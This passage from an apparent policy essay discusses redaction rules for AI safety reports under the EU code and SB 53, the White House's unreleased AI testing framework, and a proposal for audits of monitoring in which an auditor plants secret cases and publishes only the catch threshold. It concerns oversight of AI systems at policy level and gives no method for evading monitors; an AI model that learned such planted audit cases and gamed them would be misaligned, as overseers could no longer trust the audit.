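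Existing rules partly follow this approach. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives a company's model reports largely unredacted, while the public version can leave out details that would weaken the safeguards. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. The public can then see that something is missing, and the full text still exists if an investigator needs it later.

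The US government has been more secretive about its own testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary framework it finalised in August. Tech Policy Press proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a government review while keeping the red-team tests classified. The same division would work for audits of monitoring. An auditor could publish, for example, that it planted 200 cases and that the company had to catch at least 150, while keeping the cases themselves secret.
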